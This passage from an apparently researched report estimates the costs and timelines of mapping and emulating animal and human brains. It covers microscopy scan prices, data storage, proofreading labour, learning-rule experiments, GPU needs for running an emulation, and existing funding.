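| Electron microscopy, imaging only | under $100 million | under $1.40 | Imaging estimates of $200–500 million; about 1 mm³ finished, and 10–15 mm³ under way |
| Light microscopy with barcodes | $10–20 million | $0.14–0.29 | Protein barcodes in 0.01 mm³; current estimates start at $10 million |
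| DNA sequencing | $0.1–1 million | $0.001–0.014 | No whole-brain map of any animal |

The electron microscopy forecast was two to five times too low, which is fairly accurate for a step that nobody had done at close to that scale. Laboratories already had electron microscopes in 2014 and could measure how fast they worked. The group's warning about tracing was correct, and PATHFINDER suggests that the group was also right to expect large savings from better algorithms.

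The other two routes depended on chemistry that did not yet work. Marblestone and colleagues said so, and called their method a theoretical proposal. E11 Bio's protein barcodes are the closest thing to it that anyone has tried in brain tissue, but they fill the whole neuron and still rely on tracing. The 2014 paper also argued that labeling a whole brain densely would require breeding animals whose neurons all make barcodes, instead of delivering the barcodes by virus. E11 Bio's viruses missed half the neurons in its first experiment. The forecast price has hardly changed. It was $10 to $20 million in 2014, and Rodriques estimated $10 million in 2023.

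The forecast of $1 per neuron is better supported than the optical forecast was in 2014, because barcodes and PATHFINDER now both work on small samples. But nobody has run the methods it relies on together on even a cubic millimetre, so it deserves more caution than the electron microscopy forecast did.

### A human brain under electron microscopes

Schons expects the first human connectome to cost about $100 billion and later ones tens of billions. He multiplies his mouse prices by 1,000 and assumes today's prices for microscopes and storage. But he puts the first mouse connectome at $200 to $300 million, which would make the first human one $200 to $300 billion. His multiplier is also too low for imaging, because imaging costs follow volume and a human brain has 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain. Multiplying by 2,400 gives $480 to $720 billion, which is too high because some of the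 first mouse's price pays for development that would not have to be repeated.

An estimate posted online in 2026 reaches about the same $100 billion by counting microscopes. It starts from 20 electron microscopes that scan a mouse brain in four years, or 80 scope-years, and multiplies by 2,400 to get about 190,000 scope-years for a human brain. Nobody has scanned a mouse brain at this resolution, though the estimate treats the scan as already done. The 80 scope-years are calculated for microscopes that record 200 million voxels a second without a break. Based on their builders' projection, the Princeton microscopes would need about 200 scope-years for a mouse brain, and so about 480,000 for a human brain.

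The $100 billion is also near the bottom of the range that the estimate's assumptions allow. The estimate assumes that each machine costs $0.5 to $10 million, plus about the same again for maintenance over three to five years. If each machine works for five years, 190,000 scope-years take 38,000 machines, which would cost $38 billion to $760 billion with maintenance. A total of $100 billion implies a price of about $1.3 million per machine before maintenance. Multibeam machines cost $7 to $10 million. Princeton-style machines cost about $0.5 million, but at their projected speed the project would need 96,000 of them, which would cost $48 billion before maintenance, staff and tape.

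Wellcome's mouse budget provides another check because it covers the whole imaging stage. Multiplying its $200 to $300 million by 2,400 gives $480 to $720 billion, so several hundred billion dollars is a better estimate for imaging a human brain with electron microscopes at today's prices. Mass production should lower the cost, since nobody has ever ordered tens of thousands of these machines, but there is no evidence yet on by how much.

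Slicing would be just as large a job. A mouse brain yields about 200,000 slices, so a human brain divided into 2,400 blocks of that size would yield 480 million. At the fly project's loss rate of 12 slices in 7,062, more than 800,000 would be lost. Long fibres would also cross between blocks many times.

The raw images would take up about 1.2 zettabytes at one byte per voxel; Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 2 to 2.8 zettabytes. Schons puts the world's digital storage capacity in 2025 at tens to hundreds of zettabytes, so one scan could fill a noticeable share of it. One copy on hard disks at $11 per terabyte would cost $13 billion. Keeping it in the cloud at two cents per gigabyte per month would cost $24 billion a month.

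Compression would reduce the storage cost more than any fall in disk prices. Zanichelli and colleagues report methods that shrink brain images up to 128-fold. That would reduce 1.2 zettabytes to about 9 exabytes, and the cost of the disks to about $100 million. Compression may be unavoidable for a human brain, even though every later step would then work from images that software had already simplified.

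### The cheaper estimate for expansion microscopy

The same online estimate puts a human brain scan with expansion microscopy at about 16,000 scope-years and $1 to $4 billion, at least 25 times less than its figure for electron microscopy. It starts from the roughly 900,000 scope-years the scan would take at the speed LICONN has achieved, then divides by 56 because the ExA-SPIM light-sheet microscope can record voxels 56 times faster.

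Nobody has demonstrated that combination, and ExA-SPIM's voxels are far too coarse to match LICONN's resolution. The 56-fold gain is also based on the camera's top speed. At the microscope's working speed, a human scan would take about 70,000 scope-years even if the resolution were good enough.

The estimate also gives two prices for the microscopes. The first is about $4 billion, for 16,000 instruments at $175,000 to $250,000 each. The second is $0.8 to $1.6 billion, rounded to $1 to $2 billion, and covers only the parts. The first is the safer figure for a buyer, who also has to pay for assembly and testing. Both assume a one-year scan, and a five-year scan would need a fifth as many microscopes.

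| Microscope and speed | Scope-years for a human brain | Microscopes for a five-year scan | Purchase price |
|---|---|---|---|
| LICONN as demonstrated | 940,000 | 190,000 | $37–94 billion |
| SIFT light sheet, 24-fold swelling | 300,000 | 60,000 | $6 billion |
| ExA-SPIM's working speed, at LICONN's resolution | 70,000 | 14,000 | $2.4–3.5 billion |
| ExA-SPIM's top speed, at LICONN's resolution | 16,000–17,000 | 3,300 | $0.6–0.8 billion |

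Only the first row uses a speed and a resolution that one instrument has achieved together. The other rows are reasonable engineering targets, and a billion-dollar order might well produce faster instruments than any now on sale. The price is about $40 to $90 billion with today's equipment, or $1 to $4 billion if faster instruments are successfully developed.

The laboratory plan behind the estimate contains two errors that work in opposite directions. It divides the brain into 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre and allows 6.5 hours to mount and image each. But LICONN took that long for less than a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that speed, a full block would take about 6,800 hours, or more than nine months, and even with the 56-fold gain it would take five days. Imaging would take longer than all the chemistry, and a one-year project would have about 30,000 blocks in progress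 at any time instead of 6,500.

The plan also overstates the size of each swollen block. A block one millimetre wide that swells 16-fold becomes 16 millimetres wide and takes up about 4 millilitres of gel, but the plan gives 16 centimetres and 4 litres. This mistake leads to a laboratory holding 25 to 30 cubic metres of gel at once, although the entire human brain, swollen 16-fold, would fill only about 5 cubic metres. Schons's calculation of about 18 cubic metres and 19 tonnes for 24-fold swelling is consistent with that volume. At the correct size, 30,000 blocks would hold about 120 litres of gel, so the space to store them would be a minor expense.

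Staff could cost more than the plan suggests. It allows about 1.5 hours of hands-on work per block, or 900 person-years in all. But LICONN's published accuracy was measured on slices 50 micrometres thick, and chemicals take about 400 times as long to soak through a millimetre. If technicians cut each block into 20 such slices and spent 1.5 hours on each slice, the work would take 18,000 person-years. At the $150,000 a year per employee in Schons's template, that is $2.7 billion, as much as the microscopes cost in the table's more optimistic rows. Robots, or chemistry that works on thicker slices, would reduce this.

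Storing the raw data would also cost more than the microscopes in those rows. At LICONN's voxel size, a scan of a human brain would take up about half a zettabyte, and the disks for one copy would cost about $5.4 billion. If the scan took one year, data would arrive at about 16 terabytes a second. Schons notes that CERN's data centres handle more than 100 gigabytes a second, less than a hundredth of that rate. Software would have to compress the images as the microscopes produced them.

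The larger omission is proofreading, which neither the $100 billion nor the $1 to $4 billion includes. Proofreaders of Google and Harvard's cubic millimetre of human cortex spent more than three and a half hours on each neuron they corrected, and Zanichelli and colleagues count only 104 fully proofread neurons among some 16,000. At that pace, proofreading the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would take 300 billion hours. At the speed PATHFINDER's developers imply, it would still take 18 billion hours, or about 9 million person-years, which would cost $0.6 to $1.9 trillion at $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year.

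Barcodes are unlikely to fill this gap. Neurons have to make them while the brain is alive, so using them would mean genetically modifying most of the neurons in a living person's brain. Schons counts genetic engineering among the shortcuts that do not carry over from animals to humans. A human connectome therefore depends on software that traces unlabelled neurons with almost no human help. To bring the cost of proofreading down to $10 billion, the software would have to make proofreaders another 60 to 190 times faster than PATHFINDER does. Advanced AI may well take over the tracing, as some advocates expect, but the low price would then depend on AI progress as much as on microscopes.

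### Which costs grow with the brain and which fall with repetition

Four of the main costs (imaging, chemicals, raw storage and computing for segmentation) are proportional to brain volume. At the same resolution, each is about 2,400 times higher for a human brain than for a mouse brain. Scaling by number of neurons instead gives a factor of 1,200, which underestimates these costs by half.

Proofreading work can grow faster than volume, because longer fibres tend to contain more errors. Schons gives the example of software that makes a mistake 0.001% of the time. If that means one slice in 100,000, and slices are 40 nanometres thick, a fibre one millimetre long crosses 25,000 slices and has about a one in four chance of containing an error. A one-centimetre fibre would contain 2.5 errors on average, and a ten-centimetre fibre 25. Long fibres are a minority, but they carry the connections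 between distant regions, and the human brain has far longer ones than the mouse brain. Software that is accurate enough for a mouse brain may therefore make too many errors in a human one.

Other costs arise only once. A working recipe for staining or swelling, a program for aligning images and a trained tracing model can be reused for every later brain. Proofreading is partly a one-time cost too, since each corrected neuron also helps train the software. These costs fall most reliably with repetition, and a mouse project would pay for much of the development that a human project needs.

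Microscopes fall in between. Schons estimates $150 to $250 million for the initial infrastructure and $30 to $90 million for each mouse brain, and says the average cost per brain could fall below $50 million. On those figures, mapping one brain would cost $180 to $340 million, and mapping five would cost an average of $60 to $140 million each. Even at the low end of both ranges, a project would have to map at least eight brains to bring the average below $50 million. If each additional brain cost $90 million, the average would never fall that low.

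Even that saving requires the microscopes to still work after scanning the first brain. In the Wellcome plan, 20 machines run for five years to scan one mouse. If a machine's working life is about five years, the second mouse needs 20 new ones, and only the software and experience carry over. Microscopes fast enough to finish a brain in a year could scan five in that time.

At human scale, the fixed costs hardly matter. A development program of $250 million, enough to equip the first mouse project, is 0.25% of a $100 billion budget. Nearly all the rest goes to equipment, labour and data, whose costs grow with the amount of tissue. In Schons's estimate, later human connectomes cost less than the first mainly because they reuse its microscopes. But a project that needs 38,000 electron microscopes for five years would wear most of them out, so a second human brain might cost almost as much as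 the first unless the scan took much less time or the machines had become much cheaper.

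## From wiring diagram to working emulation

Besides a connectome, an emulation needs the strength and type of each synapse, the effects of chemicals such as dopamine, and the update rules by which neurons and synapses change with experience. Finding these out costs extra. Published estimates for the update rules range from $100 million to $10 billion.

Scans provide some of the information needed to turn a wiring diagram into an emulation. Schons describes a 2021 experiment on mouse cortex that combined electrical recordings with electron microscopy and found that larger synapses were stronger, so a modeller could estimate strength from size. Other features are almost entirely missing from scans, such as the channels through which some neurons pass current directly to each other. These channels are only a few nanometres wide, which is less than one voxel at the resolution usually budgeted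 for mouse scans.

### Recording the living brain

Modellers fit their digital neurons to recordings from living animals. Recording coverage differs greatly between species and is surprisingly poor for the adult fly. The figures below come from Schons.

| Animal | Neurons recorded at once | Share of the total | Samples per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | about 150 | about 50% | mostly 10 or fewer |
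| Larval zebrafish | about 70,000 | 70–80% | about 1 |
| Adult fruit fly | about 1,500 | about 1% | 8–12 |
| Mouse | up to 1 million | 1–2% | 6–20 |
| Human | 300–1,200 | almost none | fast enough for single spikes |

Fly neurons are small and tightly packed, especially in the visual areas. One team has imaged nearly the whole fly brain 28 times a second, but with voxels about ten times too large to separate single cells. In people, ethical limits rule out the genetic engineering that makes neurons glow, so researchers rely on implanted electrodes.

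No method has yet recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 Launched*, an online announcement of the report, is therefore too generous in describing whole-brain recording as already feasible in animals with fewer than a million neurons.

The gap is much wider for mammals. Filming a million mouse neurons 20 times a second yields 20 million data points a second. Catching every spike in all 70 million neurons would take about 200 samples a second from each, or 14 billion data points a second, 700 times more. A human brain would need 17 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a Glance*, a summary from Schons's consultancy, MxSchons, estimates that recording capacity has grown roughly fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that pace, recording a whole mouse brain is about 40 years away. Zanichelli and colleagues report faster growth, 100-fold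 since 2008, which would shorten the wait to about 24 years.

More money for microscope time would not close this gap, because microscopes can follow single neurons only about a millimetre below the surface of a living brain, and most of a mouse's brain lies deeper. If microscopes could reach the whole brain, recording its 500 cubic millimetres one at a time, for ten hours each, would cost $50 million at $10,000 an hour, which is within Schons's range.

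Because different parameter settings can produce the same activity, Zanichelli and colleagues also want experiments that switch chosen neurons on or off and record how the others respond.

### Predicting activity from dead tissue

Schons proposes to get around the recording limit with software that predicts a neuron's activity from a scan. Researchers would record small volumes of living brain, scan the same tissue, and train the software on the pairs. He compares this to Whisper, a transcription program trained on 680,000 hours of speech matched with text. He calls the idea speculative and unproven.

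Schons's plan takes two volumes of about one cubic millimetre from each mouse. One comes from the same region in every animal, so that the software can learn how individuals differ, and the other comes from a different region each time. Each volume gets about ten hours of recording at 200 samples a second or more. Schons doesn't know whether a useful program would need 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mm³-hours of recordings (cubic millimetres multiplied by hours recorded). He thinks the price per cubic millimetre could fall from $100 million in the MICrONS project to between $0.5 million and $5 million. The table combines these figures.

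| Data needed (mm³-hours) | Tissue (mm³) | Mice | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 5 | $5–50 million |
| 1,000 | 100 | 50 | $50–500 million |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 500 | $0.5–5 billion |

MICrONS recorded its cubic millimetre for about two hours, so even the first row requires 50 times as much data. Schons suggests spending $50 to $100 million on feasibility studies. That amount would pay for the first row at any price in his range, but it would pay for the second only if the price fell to $1 million per cubic millimetre or less.

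The recordings Schons wants are also beyond current methods. Imaging at 200 samples a second has reached tens of thousands of neurons, and sessions usually consist of short bursts that add up to a few hours. Many neurons extend for several millimetres, so a one-millimetre cube cuts off much of their input. Schons expects errors in predicting how distant regions interact.

Staining the scanned tissue for receptors, ion channels and other proteins would help the software, but nobody knows how many proteins matter. Schons mentions 10, 50 or 100, with 500 as a reasonable upper bound. A 2026 online estimate of the cost of a human scan allows four to six proteins per imaging pass, so 50 proteins would take about ten passes and 500 about a hundred. SIFT light-sheet microscopes for one five-year pass over a mouse brain would cost $2.6 million. That comes to about $26 million for 50 proteins and $260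 million for 500, before antibodies and labour.

A project could probably avoid most of this cost by staining small samples for many proteins, finding which proteins improve the predictions, and staining the whole brain only for those. MxSchons lists labelling about 100 molecules in neural tissue among projects that cost roughly $1 million or more.

Staining cannot show an animal's dopamine or hormone levels while it was behaving. To measure these levels, researchers engineer cells that glow when a particular molecule binds to them. According to Schons, nobody can yet track these signals reliably over long periods.

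### The price of the update rules

Some synapses strengthen or weaken within seconds, some change for minutes or hours after learning, and others form or vanish over days and weeks. Most existing models keep their long-term connections fixed, so they might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form a lasting memory.

A scan can't supply the rules for how synapses change with learning, because it destroys the tissue. Nobody can image a synapse at nanometre resolution, let the animal learn something, and then image the same synapse again.

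According to the online estimate, small errors in these rules would do more damage than small errors in the wiring. Benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) impair memory formation, and a change to a single building block of one enzyme measurably affects how people think. Yet people who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak. On this view, an emulation with slightly wrong rules might resemble the original brain on long-term medication. The analogy is loose because drugs also change how neurons respond from moment to moment, but it suggests that an emulation meant to run for days would need accurate rules.

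The most direct way to learn the rules is to experiment on cultured neurons. Technicians would grow neurons from human stem cells in small wells for one to three months, stimulate them in a defined way, preserve them at a chosen moment, and stain and photograph them. Each experiment gives one measurement of the state of one kind of neuron at one interval after one stimulus. The online estimate puts the cost at $30 to $100 per measurement. Its author calls the figures rough and worked them out with Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

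| Measurements | Microscopes | Culture systems | Equipment | Consumables | Total for a one-year campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | $2–5 million | $0.5 million | about $5 million |
| 1 million | 60 | 5 | $20–40 million | $50 million | about $100 million |
| 10 million | 600 | 50 | $200–400 million | $500 million | $0.5–1 billion |
| 100 million | 6,000 | 500 | $2–4 billion | $3–5 billion | $5–10 billion |

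The table's arithmetic is correct. A microscope that spends half an hour on each measurement makes about 17,000 a year, so making a million in one year takes about 60 microscopes. In that row, equipment and consumables cost $70 to $90 million, which leaves only $10 to $30 million for staff and analysis.

The one-year deadline raises the costs in the larger rows. Making 100 million measurements over five years instead would require a fifth of the equipment and reduce the combined cost of equipment and consumables from $5 to $9 billion to about $3.4 to $5.8 billion. Consumables would then be most of that cost, so cheaper cell culture would save more than cheaper microscopes.

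The main uncertainty is how many measurements are needed. Researchers used about a hundred recordings to work out the classic rule for how spike timing changes the strength of one type of synapse. Detailed models of a single chemical pathway have taken 1,000 to 10,000 measurements. The human brain has roughly 100 to 1,000 genetically distinct types of neuron. If each type followed its own rules regardless of context, 1,000 types at 1,000 measurements each would take a million measurements.

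But a synapse joins two neurons, and its rule may depend on the types of both. With 100 types there are 10,000 possible pairs, and with 1,000 types there are a million. At a hundred recordings per pair, that gives 1 million to 100 million measurements, the same range as the estimate. Many pairs never connect, which would lower the number. Hormones, sleep and neighbouring cells could raise it, since each extra condition means repeating the experiments.

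According to the online estimate, the experiments would cost about as much as a $4 billion human scan at 10 million measurements, and roughly ten times as much at 100 million. But the figures in its own table are much lower, at $0.5 to $1 billion for 10 million measurements and $5 to $10 billion for 100 million. On those figures, the experiments would cost as much as the scan at about 40 to 80 million measurements. If the human scan used electron microscopes and cost $100 billion or more, even 100 million measurements would add no more than a tenth to the cost. For a mouse, whose first connectome might cost $200 to $300 million, the experiments would cost more than the scan after only 2 to 6 million measurements.

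Working out the rules should cost less for later brains. If most differences between people lie in their wiring, one set of rules could serve many emulations, with adjustments for genetic differences. A mouse program would probably have to pay for its own set, because the rules may differ between species. Cultured cells may behave differently from cells in an adult brain, so researchers would have to check the rules in living animals.

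Computer simulation is a possible substitute for laboratory measurement. In 2025, researchers simulated ten seconds of one chemical pathway in a single dendritic spine, which took about 2,400 processor-hours. The online estimate scales this up to longer periods and more pathways, giving $20,000 to $2 million per simulated measurement on GPUs. Because a simulation shows every intermediate state, one might replace 10 to 100 laboratory measurements, at a cost of $200 to $200,000 for each one replaced. The laboratory is cheaper for now, though better algorithms could change that.

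### What fly models can and cannot do

Among animals with complicated behaviour, modellers have got furthest with the fruit fly. The 2024 model of feeding and grooming, from the University of California, Berkeley, covers more than 127,000 neurons. Schons writes that the researchers sent simulated sugar signals into the model's taste neurons and let the activity spread. Each neuron's firing depended on the strength of its inputs and on whether they were excitatory or inhibitory. The resulting patterns roughly matched the firing rates and rhythms of real flies.

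The test is good evidence that wiring and transmitter types can explain some simple reflexes, but it was narrow because most of the model's brain was silenced. The model does not fly, court, sing or learn.

NeuroMechFly, a separate project, simulates a fly's body that can walk, groom and steer by sight. Schons wrote in October 2025 that its makers planned to connect it to a brain model eventually. A mix of engineered controllers inspired by biology drove its movements, so the simulation did not show that the wiring map alone can make a body move. The newer map of a male fly includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which should help modellers connect a brain model to a body.

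Neuroscientists have proposed an "embodied Turing test", which a model passes when observers cannot tell its virtual body's behaviour from a recording of the real animal. Schons says that every current model fails, and that observers can easily tell a digital animal from a real one. It would therefore be wrong to call either of these fly models an uploaded fly. They also don't represent any particular fly's memories.

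### How the money divides

MxSchons concludes that experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms, is the main barrier to better models. For example, modellers have the fly's wiring and can run it on a gaming computer, but they have single-cell recordings of only 1% of its neurons. But more recordings would not fix a model that leaves out something the brain depends on. Zanichelli and colleagues say that most models omit chemical signalling, and they consider it unresolved which biological details matter.

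According to the same summary, emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, and such a project would probably cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Zanichelli and colleagues also published a cost calculator, the Guesstimator, which lets users choose an animal and an imaging method and inspect all the formulas. Schons's guide has the clearest published cost breakdown for a whole insect project.

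| Item | Budget | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One connectome with molecular labels | $1 million | 1% |
| Connectomes of 50 recorded animals | $50 million | 50% |
| 50 whole-brain recordings, with neurons switched on and off | $25 million | 25% |
| Virtual body and experiments on chemical signals | $10 million | 10% |
| Buffer | $15 million | 15% |
| Growth and pruning of connections | no estimate | |
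| Further experiments on chemical signals | no estimate | |
| Computers | negligible | |
| **Total** | **about $100 million** | |

Scanning takes half of the budget and recording takes a quarter. The budget has no line for the modellers who would fit the parameters. At the $150,000 a year per employee that Schons assumes elsewhere, 30 modellers working for five years would cost $22.5 million.

The recording cost is the most doubtful item in the budget. The budget allows $500,000 for each whole-brain recording, but nobody has recorded a whole adult fly brain at single-cell resolution. This makes the larval zebrafish a better candidate. Its aligned dataset has cost more than $10 million so far, and the $1.5 million budgeted per animal for recording and scanning is about a seventh of that, the only comparable cost.

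The scanning estimate may be too high. If each map cost $300,000, in line with Schons's forecast for later fly maps, the 50 maps would cost $15 million instead of $50 million, though molecular labels would add to that. Recording would then be the largest expense.

The two items without estimates could cost more than everything else. If learning an insect's update rules took a million measurements at the per-measurement price for cultured human neurons, the budget would double. A total in the low hundreds of millions of dollars is therefore more believable than $100 million, and even that assumes the rules are fairly simple.

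Schons's figures give a rough, partial budget for the mouse. He puts the first convincing mouse emulation at about $1 billion. The first connectome would take $200 to $300 million of that, and the studies on predicting activity $50 to $100 million. That leaves $600 to $750 million for the remaining recordings, the update rules, the virtual body and the modelling. Scanning would take 20 to 30% of the mouse budget, compared with half of the insect budget. Computing would add little, since Schons estimates that a simple mouse model would run on about 20 GPUs, at a cost of $40 an hour if each GPU costs $2 an hour.

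### Running a human emulation

Computing becomes expensive at human scale. Zanichelli and colleagues' more detailed reference case has 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, and the computer updates each of them 10,000 times a second. Each neuron takes about 3.45 million operations a second and each synapse about 80,000:

86 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 3.45 × 10<sup>6</sup> + 170 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 80,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second.

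Synapses account for 98% of the total. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU, can do about 6.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second of the kind a brain model needs, so the arithmetic alone would occupy about 209,000 H100s. Reading every synapse from memory 10,000 times a second would be far harder and could take up to 9 million H100s.

The online estimate avoids most of this work by updating a synapse only when a spike arrives. Neurons in the cortex fire about one to five times a second, so more than 99.9% of the scheduled updates change nothing important. In theory this cuts the computation for synapses by a factor of hundreds. The estimate assumes the whole model runs only 10 to 50 times faster, because GPUs are slow to access scattered memory and have to send spikes to one another. Storing numbers with 16 bits instead of 32 doubles the speed again. Adding long-term learning, which the reference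 case leaves out, roughly doubles the computation.

After these changes, about 5,000 H100s could do the arithmetic, but they could not hold the model, because every synapse must stay in memory even when idle. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the number of GPUs needed depends on memory.

| Assumption about weak synapses | Memory | H100s | Cost per hour at $2 per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove most of them | about 1 petabyte | about 10,000 | $20,000 |
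| Remove a moderate share | about 2 petabytes | about 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Keep all of them | about 3.5 petabytes | about 40,000 | $80,000 |

The first two rows depend on deleting weak synapses without changing how the brain works, which nobody has shown is possible in a detailed brain model. The third row is therefore better for planning. Even its estimate may be low, because the variables that track learning may need 32-bit precision. The model would then take up about 4.5 petabytes and need 56,000 GPUs, which would cost $112,000 an hour.

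Chips with more memory would reduce the number of GPUs needed. Schons notes that the largest now hold 288 gigabytes, so about 12,000 of them could store 3.5 petabytes. But larger chips also cost more to rent, so the hourly bill would fall only if memory became cheaper.

The speed of a human emulation is less certain than its memory needs. The online estimate is that it would run at up to five times real time. Ten times real time would be too fast, because each step would have to finish in 10 microseconds and the neuron calculations alone would take 11. But the largest run so far, the Chinese model of 86 billion neurons, was 120 times slower than real time, even though it had only about 600 synapses per neuron instead of about 2,000. No published test covers spike-by-spike updating across thousands of GPUs. At $40,000 an hour, each hour the emulation experienced would cost $8,000 at five times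 real time and $4.8 million at the Chinese model's speed.

Forecasters have guessed at a price similar to the online estimate. On the forecasting website Metaculus, 41 people answering *If and when the first whole human brain is successfully emulated* put the cost of one subjective hour at about $5,300. Their range runs from $90 to $236,000, so the agreement doesn't mean much. They were also forecasting the cost on whatever hardware exists at the time, while the online estimate uses today's rental prices.

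### Published dates and totals

Schons gives the most detailed dates for full emulations. His dates assume that an insect or fish emulation succeeds first, which he expects to take three to eight years. The Allen Institute gives the same range for the fly, but its estimate is probably not independent, since one of Zanichelli's co-authors leads mouse modelling there. The table adds the extra years and the tenfold cost increase that Schons allows for. His guide is slightly more pessimistic about the mouse than his essay is.

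| Emulation | Optimistic date | Optimistic cost | Later date | Higher cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insect or larval fish | 2028–2033 | about $100 million | no estimate | no estimate |
| Mouse | mid-2030s | about $1 billion | mid-2040s to mid-2050s | about $10 billion |
| Human | late 2040s | tens of billions | late 2060s to late 2090s | hundreds of billions |

The optimistic mouse date would leave researchers only about two years to finish a mouse if the insect emulation arrived in 2033. Schons expects whole-mouse recording to take another 20 to 50 years, so a mouse emulation in the 2030s would have to rely on predicting activity from scans. If that method fails, the later dates are more realistic, and even they may be too early.

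Schons puts the whole human emulation at tens of billions of dollars, yet he expects the first human connectome alone to cost about $100 billion at today's equipment prices. Both figures can hold only if scanning becomes much cheaper before the late 2040s. Suppose the cheapest expansion-microscopy forecast of $1 to $4 billion came true and the project needed three or four staining rounds, each costing as much as a full scan. Scanning would then cost $3 to $16 billion and the update rules $0.1 to $10 billion, for a total of about $3 to $26 billion. That would leave some room for staff, storage and computing within "tens of billions", but only if software did practically all the proofreading.

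## What $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion would buy

A complete human emulation would cost more than almost any donor could give, even under the most optimistic forecasts. Smaller gifts can pay for specific tools, maps and experiments. Their impact depends on whether someone else would have paid for the same work, since several governments, charities and wealthy individuals already fund the field.

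### Money already in the field

The biggest public funder is BRAIN CONNECTS, the NIH program that pays for Harvard's map of the mouse hippocampus. Its first 11 awards come to about $30 million a year, and the NIH expects the program to last ten years. The next applications are due in February 2027, with no upper limit on budgets, according to NJIT's grant listing, *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS)*.

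Individual grants are small compared with the cost of mapping a mouse brain. NIH's *Center for a pipeline of high throughput integrated volumetric electron microscopy* lists $5.65 million for the Allen Institute in fiscal 2024 to develop an electron microscopy (EM) pipeline for a whole mouse brain. At that rate, the five-year award would total about $28 million, roughly a tenth of Wellcome's estimate for imaging alone. NIH's *A Center for High-throughput Integrative Mouse Connectomics* lists $3.34 million for Harvard that year. Five years at that rate would total only half of the $33 million that Google reports for the Harvard-led project, so the rest probably goes to partner institutions.

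The NIH also pays for expansion microscopy. HigherGov's *LICONN for Cell-Type Connectomics* describes a $4.26 million award to the Allen Institute through May 2028. One aim is to expand tissue samples larger than a cubic millimetre 16-fold while keeping the resolution that LICONN has so far reached only in much smaller samples. A donor who paid for the same test now would partly duplicate this work.

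Wellcome and the Medical Research Council in Britain and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) in the United States helped to pay for the map of the male fly. Innovate UK's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* says that seven electron microscopes ran for a year to produce the images. Google Research supplied software and staff.

Private money is harder to count. The Astera Institute, a foundation co-founded by Jed McCaleb, has committed more than $600 million over ten years to neuroscience under Doris Tsao, who studies how brain activity represents faces and objects. That is about $60 million a year, twice as much as BRAIN CONNECTS. Given Tsao's interests, more of it will probably go to recording living brains than to mapping dead ones. Eon Systems, a start-up that openly aims to emulate the human brain, has hired the lead author of the 2024 fly model. Investors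 can fund such a company without donors, but it has less reason than a non-profit to publish its data.

BRAIN CONNECTS and the National Science Foundation (NSF) grant described below together provide about $34 million a year. Over five years, a $10 million gift would add 6% to that funding, a $100 million gift would add about 60%, and a $1 billion gift would be six times as large as the two programs combined. The comparison leaves out Wellcome, HHMI, Google and Astera, so the real shares are smaller.

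Federal support may also fall. The Atlantic Council's *How will Trump's new science strategy change US research?* reports that the president's 2027 budget request would cut the NSF by more than half and the NIH by 12%. If the NIH spread its cut evenly across programs, BRAIN CONNECTS would lose about $3.6 million a year. A donor could replace that money, and keeping a trained team together for a year or two may achieve more than spending the same amount to start a new one.

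### Why universities and companies leave a gap

A focused research organization (FRO) is a non-profit that works like a start-up, with full-time staff, a fixed lifetime and a single tool or dataset to deliver. It buys its own equipment, puts engineers and biologists on one team, and stops relying on its initial funding once other people are using its product. Convergent Research pioneered the model, and E11 Bio was one of the first FROs.

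In their essay for IFP, Marblestone and Payne argue that neither universities nor companies are suited to mapping whole brains. A university laboratory can't easily keep dozens of engineers on one goal for five years, because its researchers need publications to win permanent posts and its grants expire. A company could, but it would capture little of the value of a brain map that anyone can use. McCaleb and Chou (2026), in *Sharpening Astera's focus*, argue more generally that philanthropy should pay for work that is risky, slow or unpopular.

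The history of the field supports only part of this argument. Universities, public laboratories, HHMI and Google produced the fly maps and the MICrONS sample of mouse cortex without an FRO. An Austrian institute and Google produced LICONN. So existing institutions can make large maps and invent good methods when enough of them cooperate.

The case for an FRO is stronger for the work of turning a published recipe into a production line. Somebody has to test batches of gel chemicals, automate the slicing and find out why one slab in 20 fails. A doctoral student gets little credit for that, and no company can sell the result. But an FRO has a fixed lifetime, and when it closes, the trained staff leave and someone else has to pay to keep the machines running.

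### About $10 million to $20 million

In September 2026 the NSF awarded $19 million over five years for a National Connectomics and Ultrastructure Volume Observatory, led by Davi Bock at the University of Vermont. According to UC San Diego, $15.68 million is for instruments and new staff at Vermont, and $3.32 million is for the use of imaging and computing facilities at San Diego. Vermont will run the fast electron microscopes, while San Diego will contribute expertise in preparing samples and its supercomputer centre will manage the data.

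At prices from earlier budgets, ten beam-deflection microscopes at $500,000 each would take $5 million of Vermont's share, and the remaining $10.7 million would employ about 14 people for five years at $150,000 a year each. The ten microscopes would need 20 years to scan a mouse brain.

The Transmitter reports that Bock wants to build a pipeline for smaller comparative projects, requested by researchers who lack the technology, rather than produce another "Mount Everest" connectome. Four pilot projects will test the pipeline, including one on the mouse hippocampus. NEPM's *UVM receives $19M grant to create a national neuroscience hub* (2026) describes others on the eyes of sharks and on single-celled organisms. San Diego expects millions of gigabytes of data, or petabytes. At the 1.6 petabytes per cubic millimetre that MICrONS produced, eight petabytes would cover five cubic millimetres,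 or 1% of a mouse brain.

A similar gift would therefore advance emulation only indirectly, through better machines and more people who can run them. But once such a facility exists, small gifts can buy more. A donor could pay it to image mouse tissue with a transmission electron microscope and run PATHFINDER on the images, which would show whether the cheaper microscopes make proofreading more expensive.

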